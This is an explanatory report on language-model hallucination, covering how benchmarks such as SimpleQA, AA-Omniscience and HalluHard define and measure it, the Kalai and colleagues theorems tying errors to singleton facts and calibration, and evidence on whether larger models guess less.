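# Whether language-model hallucination is cured by scale or sustained by training incentives

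## What counts as a hallucination and how the rate is measured

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Much of what they write is true, but some of it is false, and the false parts usually read like the rest, fluent and specific, with no sign of doubt. Researchers call such a falsehood a hallucination.

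Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, define a hallucination as a plausible falsehood that a model states with confidence. In November 2025 they asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude said it was an investment fund on the New York Stock Exchange, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers were wrong. None of the chatbots abstained, either by declining to answer or by replying that it did not know.

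Researchers disagree about whether better-informed models will simply stop hallucinating. Much of the disagreement depends on published "hallucination rates", which measure different things.

### How developers make a model

The first stage is pretraining. The model processes an enormous body of text and, at each point, assigns a probability to every word that might come next. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, so that the word that did come next gets a higher probability. *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, stresses that no one labels the sentences true or false, so the model has to approximate the whole distribution of language from examples of fluent writing alone. The result is a base model, which will continue any text a user gives it. It is not yet an assistant, and may follow a question with more questions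 instead of an answer.

Post-training turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Developers fine-tune the model on sample conversations. They collect people's ratings of its answers and train it to give the kind that rate well. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a scoring procedure rewards some attempts, and training makes the rewarded behaviour more frequent. Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, have learned through reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Post-training can make abstaining, like any other behaviour, common or rare.

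### Which falsehoods count

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of hallucination. "Extrinsic" hallucination is false recall, which can occur when the user supplies no source and the model has to rely on what it learned in training. "Intrinsic" hallucination is misreporting a text the user supplied. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks about Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookstore that does not exist, and the model makes an extrinsic error by praising its collection of novels. In another, the user supplies a document that places the 2024 Olympics on Mars and asks where, according to the document, the Games took place. The model answers Paris, which is true but still an intrinsic hallucination because the document says Mars.

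The dispute about ignorance and reward is mostly about recall, since a model given the document has the fact. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) also argue in *HalluHard* that misreporting a document is hard to distinguish from failing to follow the instruction to use only that document.

Bang and colleagues count false recall as a hallucination only if it conflicts with the model's training data. If the data stop in September 2023 and the model says in late 2024 that Tokyo hosted the latest Summer Olympics, the answer is out of date but not a hallucination by their definition. This seems fair to the model, but it is hard to test because outsiders rarely know what the training data contained. Bang and colleagues use Wikipedia as a stand-in, on the assumption that most advanced models have trained on it. Fan and colleagues object that a model may have learned something different from another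 source. Kalai and colleagues' definition requires checking an answer only against the facts, so the Tokyo answer counts as a hallucination. Test writers can avoid most of the problem by choosing questions whose answers never change.

### Three outcomes and a formula

Take a factual question with one right answer and no source attached. A model can answer it correctly, answer it wrongly or abstain. Over a test of N questions, let c be the number of correct answers, i the number of incorrect ones and a the number of abstentions, so that c + i + a = N. Then:

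- accuracy = c / N
- guess rate = i / (i + a): of the questions the model does not answer correctly, the share it answers wrongly instead of abstaining
- error share = i / N: wrong answers as a share of all questions

The questions without a correct answer number i + a, which is (1 − accuracy) × N. Multiplying that by the guess rate gives i, the wrong answers. Dividing by N gives

error share = (1 − accuracy) × guess rate

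This is only a way of counting, but it separates how much a model knows from how often it answers when it does not know. People tend to confuse the two.

Two hypothetical models are given the same 1,000 questions, and for simplicity every guess they make is wrong. Model A can answer 700 correctly and guesses on 70% of the other 300, so it produces 210 falsehoods and 90 abstentions. Model B can answer only 600 correctly but guesses on just 10% of the other 400, so it produces 40 falsehoods and 360 abstentions. Model A answers more questions correctly but produces more than five times as many falsehoods. If it kept guessing at the same rate, it would have to answer about 943 of the 1,000 questions correctly to get down to 40 falsehoods.

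Some guesses are correct by chance, so measured accuracy includes some luck and the measured guess rate is lower than the true rate. If one in ten of Model A's 210 guesses were correct, a tester would record 721 correct answers and 189 wrong ones, and would calculate a guess rate of 68% instead of 70%. The effect is small for open questions with thousands of conceivable answers, but large for multiple-choice questions.

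### One name, several rates

A hallucination rate is a fraction, and testers use different denominators. A hypothetical Model C has learned only 100 of the answers and guesses on 20% of the remaining questions.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 700 | 600 | 100 |
| Wrong | 210 | 40 | 180 |
| Abstained | 90 | 360 | 720 |
| Wrong, out of all questions (error share) | 21% | 4% | 18% |
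| Wrong, out of questions not answered correctly (guess rate) | 70% | 10% | 20% |
| Wrong, out of questions attempted | 23% | 6% | 64% |

Model C is slightly better than Model A by error share, much better by guess rate, and much worse by the share of attempted answers that are wrong.

Organisations publish three different figures under the name "hallucination rate". For SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI uses the error share, which is the percentage of all questions answered wrongly. It reports 22% correct answers, 52% abstentions and 26% errors for gpt-5-thinking-mini, a small reasoning model, and gives the 26% as the model's hallucination rate in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, uses the guess rate, which divides errors by errors plus abstentions, and would get 33% from the same answers. Bang and colleagues divide errors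 by attempted answers and would get 54%.

### How four tests work

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, an OpenAI benchmark of 4,326 questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). Human trainers wrote each question to have a single indisputable answer that would not change over time, and gave a web page as evidence. A second trainer then answered it independently, and the team dropped the question if the two answers differed. The writers also checked each question against four responses from OpenAI's own models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and kept it only if at least one response was wrong. Because the questions were selected this way, the error rate on SimpleQA is not an estimate of how often a chatbot is wrong in ordinary use.

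A ChatGPT model compares each response with the reference answer and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. Hedging a definite answer doesn't change its grade, so "I'm not sure, but I think it was X" is correct if X is right and incorrect if X is wrong. An answer that is too vague counts as not attempted, such as "more than 50,000" when the reference answer is 120,000. The rule for hedges fits poorly with the idea of a hallucination as a *confident* falsehood, because a model that expresses doubt about a wrong answer gets the same mark as one that states it confidently. Kalai and colleagues concede that the three-way split is deliberately simple and that tests should eventually handle phrases like "I would guess".

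OpenAI has published far less about PersonQA. The *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, a safety report released alongside the models, describes it as a dataset of questions and publicly available facts about people. The card reports an accuracy and a hallucination rate but omits the number of questions, the grading rules and the denominator. The hallucination rate is most likely the error share, given how OpenAI treats SimpleQA, but the PersonQA figures alone do not confirm this. Soon after the release, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) wrote that, as far as he could tell, OpenAI had shared no further details.

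*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes Artificial Analysis's test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. An automated agent writes the questions from authoritative sources, then revises or removes ambiguous ones and filters for difficulty by trying them on leading models. The models under test have no search tools and are told to answer only if confident, because abstaining is better than a wrong answer. SimpleQA's questions don't contain this instruction, which is another reason not to compare the two tests' rates.

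In the original version, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash grades the responses, using four marks instead of three. For a question about the heating value of coke, where the reference answer is 24.8, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a response that admits to not knowing is not attempted. Jackson and colleagues compute the hallucination rate as i / (p + i + a), where p, i and a are the numbers of partially correct, incorrect and not attempted responses. The error-share formula still holds, because the denominator still includes every response that isn't fully correct. But a model can now lower its guess rate by being imprecise as well as by abstaining. The firm's headline figure is a net score, which adds a point for each correct answer, subtracts one for each incorrect answer and scales the result to run from −100 to 100.

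Artificial Analysis released 600 of the questions to the public in its launch article, *AA-Omniscience* (2025). The current version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, dates from October 2026 and drops questions that had become too easy to distinguish between models. Most models score lower on v1.1 than on the original, although the models have not changed, so scores are comparable only within a version.

HalluHard differs from other tests in that its answers are long. Fan and colleagues assembled 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. A second language model plays the user and writes two follow-up questions, for three turns per conversation. Every question includes an instruction to cite sources for factual claims. Outside programming, an automated judge picks out individual claims and looks up the cited sources, reading the full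 text where it can, including PDFs. The judge then checks whether the source exists and whether it supports the claim. If either check fails, the claim counts as a hallucination. Fan and colleagues give the example of a sentence that correctly cites the SimpleQA paper but describes its questions as time-sensitive, when the paper requires that answers not change over time.

The rate is the number of hallucinated claims divided by the number of claims the judge could verify, from a sample of five claims per response. For programming, where citations are rare, the judge checks the whole response and counts it as hallucinated if it contains any invented package, import or function call.

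Neither calculation counts abstentions. A model that declines to say something makes no claim and adds nothing to the denominator, so a reader cannot work out a guess rate from HalluHard. HalluHard also tests whether claims are supported rather than whether they are true, so a true statement with a made-up reference fails.

Errors in long answers can be counted per claim or per response. OpenAI tested its GPT-5 models on prompts typical of real ChatGPT conversations and reported both the share of factual claims that contain an error and the share of responses that contain at least one major error. The two rates can differ widely. If a response makes 20 claims and each has an independent 2% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%.

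Graders also make mistakes. Wei and colleagues read 300 of the SimpleQA grader's decisions and disagreed with only two. They also estimate that about 3% of the questions are faulty, for instance because reputable sources contradict each other. Some 30 faulty questions per 1,000 hardly matter for a model with hundreds of wrong answers, but they could account for a good part of the total for one like Model B, which has 40. Judging long answers is harder. Fan and colleagues' judge agreed with human annotators on 87.9% of decisions about whether a source supported a claim, while two humans agreed with each other on 92.5%. OpenAI found 75% agreement between its grader and humans on the ChatGPT conversations, though staff who reviewed the disagreements concluded that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the humans did. A gap of a few points between models on such tests is therefore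 weak evidence of a real difference.

### Two explanations and what they predict

The simpler explanation is that models hallucinate because they lack knowledge. Training text contains many facts only once and omits many others, and a model trained to continue text will produce something even when it doesn't know the answer. On this view, a larger model with more training data produces fewer falsehoods because it has fewer gaps in its knowledge, and a search tool helps by filling those gaps. OpenAI reasons this way about o4-mini, writing that smaller models have less world knowledge and tend to hallucinate more. If ignorance is the only cause, falsehoods should fall as accuracy rises, and changing how developers reward a model should make little difference unless it also changes what the model knows.

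Kalai and colleagues give the fullest statement of the incentive explanation. They accept that pretraining leaves gaps in a model's knowledge, but argue that guessing survives the later training meant to remove it because most tests give a point for a lucky guess and nothing for "I don't know", and developers choose among models by their test scores. If they are right, how often a model guesses should depend on training choices, so a very knowledgeable model could still guess often and a model that knows little could guess rarely. OpenAI gives the example of a question in Māori. A small model that knows no Māori can simply decline to answer, whereas a model that knows some has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right.

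Both explanations can be true because they concern different factors in the formula. The model's ignorance determines the first factor, 1 − accuracy, while Kalai and colleagues argue that reward determines much of the second. The view that scale cures hallucination is right that a model with perfect accuracy would have nothing left to guess about, but OpenAI replies that some questions have no answer that any model could find.

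However, the guess rate is an imperfect measure of how rewards affect guessing. A model may give a wrong answer even though its own probabilities indicate doubt, or because those probabilities are badly wrong and indicate none. Different rewards might stop the first kind of error without affecting the second. The guess rate also depends on the questions. Fan and colleagues found that models abstained more readily on invented artworks and papers than on obscure real ones, perhaps because the training data contains just enough about an obscure work to make a guess worthwhile. As a model learns more, the mix of things it does not know will change, so its guess rate may change even if the rewards stay the same.

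## Why training on true text still produces false statements

Some of a model's false statements are copied from its training text, which contains mistakes, conspiracy theories and out-of-date claims. But Kalai and colleagues prove that a model trained only on true text would still write some false statements, and they put a minimum on how often it would do so. OpenAI released the first version of the proof in September 2025, and *Nature* published the final one in April 2026. The proof applies to base models. Kalai and colleagues explain the guessing that survives post-training with a separate argument about how test writers grade answers.

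The proof is about models that fit the training text well and give some probability to statements absent from it. A program that repeated a random training document word for word would make no errors, and neither would one that answered everything with "I don't know", but both would be poor at predicting new text, which is what pretraining optimises. A model that matched the true distribution of language exactly would also make no errors, but it would need a prohibitive amount of data.

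### Writing compared with judging

Kalai and colleagues relate writing true statements to the easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid. They divide a finite set of plausible statements into V, the valid ones, and E, the errors. "I don't know Zdan's birthday" belongs in V. The distribution of the training text is p, which gives no probability to anything in E, and p̂ is the distribution the trained model has learned. The generative error rate, err, is the probability that a statement the model writes is in E.

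The judging task is to classify statements as valid or invalid. Half the test statements come from the training distribution and are valid. The other half are picked uniformly at random from E, the set of errors. Any language model can be used as a classifier for this task because it assigns a probability to every statement. A statement is classified as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the size of E, and as invalid otherwise. The misclassification rate, err_iiv ("iiv" stands for "is it valid?"), is the share of test statements classified incorrectly.

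Theorem 1 links the two rates:

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The term |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of errors. This ratio is tiny when there are many ways to be wrong. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between how often the model writes statements to which it assigns a probability above the threshold and how often those statements occur in the training distribution.

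The proof looks separately at what happens above and below the threshold.

1. Suppose the model rates a false statement above the threshold, so that the rule wrongly accepts it. The statement makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model writes it with a probability of more than 1/|E|. It therefore adds at least twice as much to the generative error rate as to the misclassification rate.
2. Now suppose the model rates a valid statement below the threshold, so that the rule wrongly rejects it. Valid statements make up half the test, so doubling the misclassification from all such statements gives the share of training text that lies below the threshold.
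3. The share of the model's own output that lies below the threshold is the same, to within δ.
4. Valid statements can account for very little of that output. There are at most |V| of them, each with a probability of at most 1/|E|, so together they make up at most |V|/|E|. The rest is false.
5. Adding the errors above and below the threshold gives the theorem.

Suppose, for example, that the training data omit one person's birthday, and the plausible statements are the 365 possible dates, of which one is true and 364 are false. Nothing in the data favors any date, so the model gives each a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364. The rule therefore correctly rejects the false dates but also rejects the true one, and err_iiv is 50%. No date's probability is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The theorem gives a minimum error rate of 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, and the model's actual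 error rate is 364/365, which also rounds to 99.7%.

The theorem constrains err and δ together, so a model could avoid errors by having a large δ. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining prevents this. Pretraining minimises a loss, the average of −log p̂(x) over the training text. Suppose we multiply the probabilities of all the statements above the threshold by a constant, then rescale so that the total is still 1. At a constant of 1, the slope of the loss with respect to the constant equals δ in size. If δ is not zero, a small adjustment would lower the loss, so training has not finished. This assumes only that the model is flexible enough to make the adjustment.

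### Facts that appear once

The error rate in telling valid statements from invalid ones, err_iiv, depends on the kind of statement. Correct spelling follows patterns that recur in the training text, so a good model can tell it from misspelling. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that has not seen a person's birthday can do no better than chance.

Getting an error rate from this requires knowing how often the model will face a fact that its training data omitted. Kalai and colleagues adapt an estimator that Alan Turing devised and the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. If a birdwatcher records 1,000 birds, and 50 of them belong to species that appear only once in the record, the Good–Turing estimate is that the next bird has a 5% chance of belonging to a new species. This is because, if the record were shuffled, the last bird would be new only if its species appeared nowhere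 else in the record, which is true of 50 birds in 1,000. Statisticians call the probability of meeting something new the missing mass.

The singleton rate is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples. If 200 of 1,000 birthday statements are about people whose birthdays are stated only once, the singleton rate is 20%, and a base model should be wrong in at least about 20% of the birthday statements it produces. The rate is a share of statements rather than people, so if Einstein's birthday appears 300 times, it counts 300 times in the total.

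The number of singletons indicates how many facts are missing from the training data, and the model's errors are about those missing facts. A model may still memorise every fact that appeared only once.

Theorem 3 gives the exact bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99%:

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here sr is the singleton rate, N is the number of training examples, and min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers for any question. For birthdays the second term is 2/364, or about 0.5%. With a billion training examples the third term is also about 0.5%, so a singleton rate of 20% gives a minimum error rate of about 19% if δ is zero. With a million examples the third term is about 12%, which makes the bound much weaker.

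The training data carry no information about the missing birthdays, so the proof can treat them as chosen after training has finished. However the rule classifies each date, it will then be wrong half the time on average for those people, and Theorem 1 doubles that error rate.

Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated model whose error rate is no higher than about the singleton rate, so their lower bound on errors cannot be raised much. This model memorises every answer it has seen. Asked about anyone else, it abstains as often as the training distribution does and otherwise picks a date at random. It also shows why adding "I don't know" to the training text would not solve the problem. People write "I don't know" when they lack the answer themselves, and obituary writers know the date. A model that imitates them learns how often people abstain, which has little to do with what the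 model itself has missed.

The capitals of countries, by comparison, each appear many times in the training data. Their singleton rate is close to zero, so the theorem does not imply that models must make errors about them. In practice, models rarely get capitals wrong.

### Errors that a better model can remove

A low singleton rate does not guarantee correct answers, because a model can also be bad at representing a pattern in its data. OpenAI gives the example of asking how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3, although there is only one. The model was not missing a fact, but language models process text in chunks called tokens, here D, EEP, SEE and K, which makes letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spelled the word out and counted correctly. If the two models had similar training data, the error came from a limitation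 of DeepSeek-V3 rather than from its data.

Trigram models, which were dominant in the 1980s and 1990s, can be proved to have the same problem. They predict each word from the previous two. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" or "He lost it and was completely out of", a trigram model uses only "out of", so it makes the same prediction for both, although the first should end with "her mind" and the second with "his mind". If both openings are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time however much text it trains on.

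Invented references to books and articles probably also stem from the model's limits rather than gaps in the data. Authors publicise their work, so most titles appear on several web pages, CVs and publication lists, and few should occur only once in the training data. Yet invented references are a notorious kind of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database built from the same text. If so, a larger model or a lookup tool could remove these errors, whereas no improvement to the network could recover a birthday that the data omit.

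### The original theorem and an experiment

The singleton result comes from Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). They begin with a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich at a named restaurant last Tuesday. Such sentences are common, so a phone keyboard is right to suggest "sandwich" after "tuna". But a program that uses the same probabilities to make up such sentences will nearly always write something false. Kalai and Vempala call a fact that appears once in the training data a "monofact" and prove that the hallucination rate is at least the monofact rate minus miscalibration, apart from small terms. If half of the posts about lunch in the training data appear only once, about half of those that a calibrated model writes should be false. Kalai and colleagues later extended the result to cover questions and abstentions.

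Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested how the hallucination rate changes with the monofact rate, the share of facts that appear only once in training. They first used bigram models, which predict each item from the one before. Each model trained on 10,000 film records listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. After "drama", for example, a model chose among the years that had followed "drama" in training, so it could combine parts of true records into a false one. Miao and Kearns varied the monofact rate from 0% to 100% by changing how often records were repeated, and the hallucination rate rose with it in a roughly straight line from about 0% to about 50%.

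The slope is therefore about half what it would be if the hallucination rate equalled the monofact rate. This is consistent with the theorem, which subtracts miscalibration, because miscalibration also rose. But a real model's error rate cannot be inferred from its singleton rate alone. Miao and Kearns found that the exact relationship varied a good deal with the model and the data, and they claim only the general pattern.

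Miscalibrating a model on purpose, by giving extra weight to a few training examples, can reduce hallucination. In bigram models trained on 5,000 records, adding weight to 312 of them, about 6%, halved hallucination in some cases. The models became overconfident about those records and wrote them more often, which left less probability for invented ones.

Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned four small neural language models on 10,000 synthetic biographies. Lower monofact rates again went with less hallucination. With a monofact rate of about 28%, repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training cut hallucination by roughly 40% in T5-Small. The model's accuracy on direct questions held steady, but it would have kept improving without the repetition. Late repetition increased hallucination in both versions of GPT-2, whose design is closer to that of today's chatbots. Repeating examples early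 in training reduced hallucination in those two models by 8–10%.

This is good evidence for the mechanism in small models trained on artificial data, but weak evidence about the size of the effect in a model trained on much of the web. It is also not fully independent, because the paper lists its reviewers as A.K. of OpenAI and S.S.V. of Georgia Tech, whose initials and employers match those of Kalai and Vempala.

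### How realistic the assumptions are

Assuming error-free data probably makes the bound too low, since a model trained on falsehoods can also repeat them. But Kalai and Vempala concede that some messy features of real text could have the opposite effect. For example, documents usually contain several facts, which might make models less likely to hallucinate.

The bound is also useful only when there are far more false candidates than true ones. Birthdays and citations easily meet this condition. A yes-or-no question does not, because it has one right answer and one wrong one. |V|/|E| is then 1, and Theorem 1 does not guarantee any errors. Kalai and colleagues cover multiple-choice questions with a separate theorem.

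The assumption that facts are arbitrary is more doubtful, because many real facts can be partly predicted from other information. Kalai and Vempala, for example, expect fewer hallucinations about people who eat the same lunch every day. When a model can narrow an unseen fact down to a few candidates, it will guess right more often than the singleton rate suggests.

Real training sets are not random samples either. Developers remove duplicate documents, which can turn a repeated fact into a singleton. This raises the singleton rate without changing which facts are missing, so the rate can overstate how much is missing. Users also don't ask about facts in the same proportions as they appear in the training text. Kalai and colleagues expect this mismatch to raise the error rate. It will for people who ask about obscure officials, but people who ask mostly about celebrities and capitals will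 see fewer errors than the theorem predicts.

Calibration matters most, because the bound disappears without it. The usual evidence for calibration is a multiple-choice exam on which GPT-4's probabilities matched its results closely before reinforcement learning and less closely afterwards. Kalai and Vempala point out that their theorem uses a different kind of calibration, which concerns the probability of a whole fact, however the model words it. This probability is infeasible to calculate for many models. The δ in Theorem 1 is easier to estimate because it involves only one threshold, but the main support for its being small in real base models is the argument about the loss.

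### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Other researchers have made the stronger claim that no language model can be free of hallucination. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) prove a version of it in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, using diagonalisation. They list all the models in some family and all possible inputs, then define the "truth" so that the correct answer to the first input differs from the first model's output, the correct answer to the second input differs from the second model's, and so on. Every model on the list is then wrong on at least one input. A slightly different construction makes every model wrong on infinitely many inputs, whatever its size, design or training data. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) repeats the argument and concludes that even the largest and best-trained model will hallucinate on some queries.

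The proof is valid, but it has little to do with chatbots that invent birthdays. Its "truth" is a function built so that every model on the list gets some answer wrong, and nothing suggests that the questions people ask resemble it. The formal definition also counts any output except the single correct one as a hallucination, which would include "I don't know", but Xu and colleagues accept in their discussion that a model that never answers never hallucinates. They also say that the theorem for all computable models does not apply to a model that can consult outside knowledge, such as a database.

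Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, add that infinitely many errors can still be rare. For instance, a model could be wrong about all of the infinitely many inputs longer than a million characters without any user noticing. They prove that enough good data can make the probability of a hallucination as small as one likes. But they assume no patterns in language, so "enough" presumably means data that cover nearly everything users will ask, leaving a missing mass close to zero.

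Other work concerns breadth, or how much of the full range of valid text a model can produce. Das and Srivastava (2026) report in *Innovation* that Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan showed that a program that sees only valid examples of an unknown language can eventually produce new strings that are all valid. But Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) show in *On the Limits of Language Generation* that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid output or miss part of the range of valid output, a failure known as mode collapse.

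In response to claims that hallucination is inevitable, OpenAI argues that this is true only of base models. A system would never hallucinate if it combined a calculator with a database of fixed questions, such as "What is the chemical symbol for gold?", and said "I don't know" to everything else.

The birthday example shows how a model can avoid errors by abstaining without violating Theorem 3. Suppose the data omit 20% of the birthdays that people would mention, and the model says "I don't know" to all of those. Its error rate falls to zero, but δ rises to 20% because the model abstains where people would have written a date. Subtracting this δ from the singleton rate, which is also 20%, leaves a minimum error rate of zero.

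A large δ seems a minor drawback for an assistant. Users don't need a chatbot to say "I don't know" exactly as often as people do in writing. A model with a large δ can also still give an honest estimate of its confidence when someone asks, since δ concerns only how well its output matches the training text. Losing breadth is more serious, because a system limited to a fixed list of answers cannot draft a letter or explain an unfamiliar program.

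Das and Srivastava argue that giving up calibration is not enough to prevent hallucination. They say a model "innovates" if it gives any probability to statements outside its training data, and they prove that such a model almost certainly hallucinates. Suppose at most 1,000 statements are true and a million remain unseen. If the unseen statements are equally likely to be true, each has at most a 0.1% chance. Any unseen statement the model produces will therefore almost certainly be false, whether the model spreads its probability over many of them or concentrates it on one.

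The argument's weak point is its premise that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. That premise is reasonable for birthdays but not for arithmetic, where a model that has learned the rules can write "17 < 124398" correctly without having seen it. A model could therefore keep innovating where there are patterns and abstain where there are none, if it could tell the two apart. Das and Srivastava themselves suggest that feedback on a model's output may reduce hallucination while still letting it innovate.

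### What more data and larger models can change

A larger network can store more of its training data and learn patterns that a smaller one misses, so errors such as miscounted letters and garbled references should become rarer with size. Size alone cannot supply a fact that appears nowhere in the data, so improvement on arbitrary facts depends on how quickly additional text supplies the missing ones.

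If the set of facts were fixed, more text would turn singletons into repeated facts and soon cover almost all of them. With a million people whose birthdays were equally likely to be mentioned, the singleton rate would be about 37% after a million birthday statements, 5% after three million, and less than 1% after five million.

Real text mentions a few people constantly and most people hardly ever. Kalai and Vempala observe that with distributions of this shape, a constant fraction of the entities in a dataset often appear exactly once, however large the dataset grows. The singleton rate can still fall, because it is a share of all statements rather than of distinct entities, and repeated mentions of famous people add to that total. But it may fall slowly. Suppose the number of distinct facts grows as N^0.8, where N is the number of statements, and a fixed share of those facts are singletons.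 Ten times as much text would then reduce a singleton rate of 20% only to about 13%, and halving the rate would take 32 times as much text.

In a related result, Das and Srivastava conclude, without assuming any particular distribution, that as long as a model puts a given amount of probability on unseen arbitrary statements, most of that probability goes to false ones. Their bound does not depend on the size of the training set. Kalai and Vempala's bound, under their weaker assumptions, disappears once the training set is large enough, which leaves open the possibility that enough data would end hallucination.

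New facts also appear every day in obituaries, minutes of town meetings and personal posts, and many of them will never be repeated. A search tool can find the facts that someone has published, but not a birthday that appears in no public document.

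## Error rates as models have grown and been replaced

The theorems about pretraining give a minimum error rate for base models, but nobody can use them to calculate how many falsehoods a particular chatbot will produce. To measure that, researchers give the same questions to models of different sizes, or to each new model and the one it replaced. In the earliest of these tests, larger models did worse. Accuracy has since risen with size and with most new generations, while the guess rate has gone up in some models and down in others.

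### When larger models did worse

In 2021, Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published TruthfulQA, a test of 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions. One question is what happens to people who crack their knuckles a lot. The largest models were generally the least truthful. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, was 17% less truthful than a model of the same family with 125 million. Lin and colleagues' explanation was that misconceptions are common in human writing, so a model that predicts such writing better also repeats them more.

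TruthfulQA's design also contributed to the larger models' lower scores. About half the test excluded questions that the largest version of GPT-3 consistently got right, which put that model at a disadvantage. The scoring also counted "I have no comment" as truthful, and the smallest models often gave replies with little content, so a small model could score as more truthful while knowing less. The trend of larger models scoring lower did not last. In 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4, after training on human feedback, did much better on TruthfulQA than GPT-3.5.

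In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Lexin Zhou and colleagues compared models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and reformatting information. They classified each response as correct, incorrect or avoidant. Larger models, and models with more post-training, answered more questions correctly. They also avoided far fewer questions, and many of the answers they gave instead were wrong.

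This is a fair description of the models of 2020 to 2023, but it makes the early ones look more cautious than they were. Zhou and colleagues counted off-topic replies as avoidant. Small base models often give such replies, but an off-topic reply doesn't show that the model recognised a gap in its knowledge.

### Larger models know more

The best evidence about size comes from open-weight models, because their parameters are public, while OpenAI and Google do not disclose the size of their main models. Jackson and colleagues found that open-weight models with more parameters were clearly more accurate on AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis's test of hard factual questions. Two very large models, Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek R1, topped that group when the test appeared in November 2025. Grok 4 had the highest accuracy overall, and Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes it, had just revealed that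 it has 3 trillion parameters. Jackson and colleagues suggest that its size may explain its lead.

Higher accuracy reduces falsehoods even if a model is no more willing to abstain when it doesn't know the answer. Suppose a model answers 60% of a set of questions correctly and guesses wrong on 90% of the rest. It gives false answers to 36% of the questions. A successor that guesses just as readily gives false answers to 9% if it answers 90% correctly, and to less than 2% if it answers 98% correctly.

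Models may already be near that last figure on much of what people ask them. AA-Omniscience does not measure this, because its questions are filtered for difficulty. One example in the grader's instructions is a question about which county contained the 79-acre farm in a 1963 Arkansas Supreme Court case. Few users need to know that, so a model can do badly on the test and still be right nearly all the time in everyday use.

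Broad training seems to help in specialist fields too. *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) tested seven general-purpose models and four medical models on seven medical tasks. The median share of responses free of hallucination was 76.6% for the general-purpose models and 51.3% for the medical ones. Kim and colleagues conclude that safety comes from the reasoning and broad knowledge models develop during large-scale pretraining.

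That conclusion goes somewhat beyond what the experiment shows. It tested only eleven models, and general and specialised models can differ in age and post-training as well as breadth of training. Physicians who examined the remaining hallucinations also traced 64–72% of them to faulty reasoning about causes or timing rather than gaps in knowledge. A larger model may well reason better, but the ignorance explanation would not account for that improvement.

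In the long answers from Fan and colleagues' HalluHard conversations, a company's larger models also generally made fewer unsupported claims than its smaller ones.

### The guess rate does not follow size

Jackson and colleagues found that larger open-weight models do not consistently have lower guess rates. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B achieved a better net score (correct answers minus wrong ones) than larger versions of Kimi K2, because its guess rate of 51% was among the lowest at the time. NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 9B V2, which has 9 billion parameters, also outscored models of similar or greater size. Models with strong general ability sometimes guessed often too. The open-weight models gpt-oss-120b and MiniMax M2 did well on Artificial Analysis's combination of ten other benchmarks but guessed so often that they did badly on this one.

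Claude 4.5 Haiku, the smallest model in Anthropic's range, answered only 16% of the questions correctly and guessed wrong on 26% of the rest, for an overall error rate of 22%. GPT-5, at its "high" setting, answered more than twice as many correctly (39%), but it guessed wrong on 81% of the rest, so its overall error rate was also more than twice as high, at 49%.

A model can easily achieve a low guess rate if it doesn't have to be useful. In an Artificial Analysis ranking from before October 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, which has about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate, at 1%. A model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%, and Jackson and colleagues point out that it would have ranked fourth of 36 on net score in November 2025. The models they tested, however, attempted too many questions. All but one attempted at least 65%, even though the instructions asked them to admit when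 they did not know.

DeepSeek V4 allows a cleaner comparison of sizes because the company released two versions together in April 2026. V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and V4 Flash has 284 billion. At maximum effort, Artificial Analysis measured guess rates of 94% for Pro and 96% for Flash. Pro was more accurate, but despite being almost six times as large, it guessed almost as often when it lacked the answer. Pro's net score of −10 implies it got about 43% of the questions right and 53% wrong.

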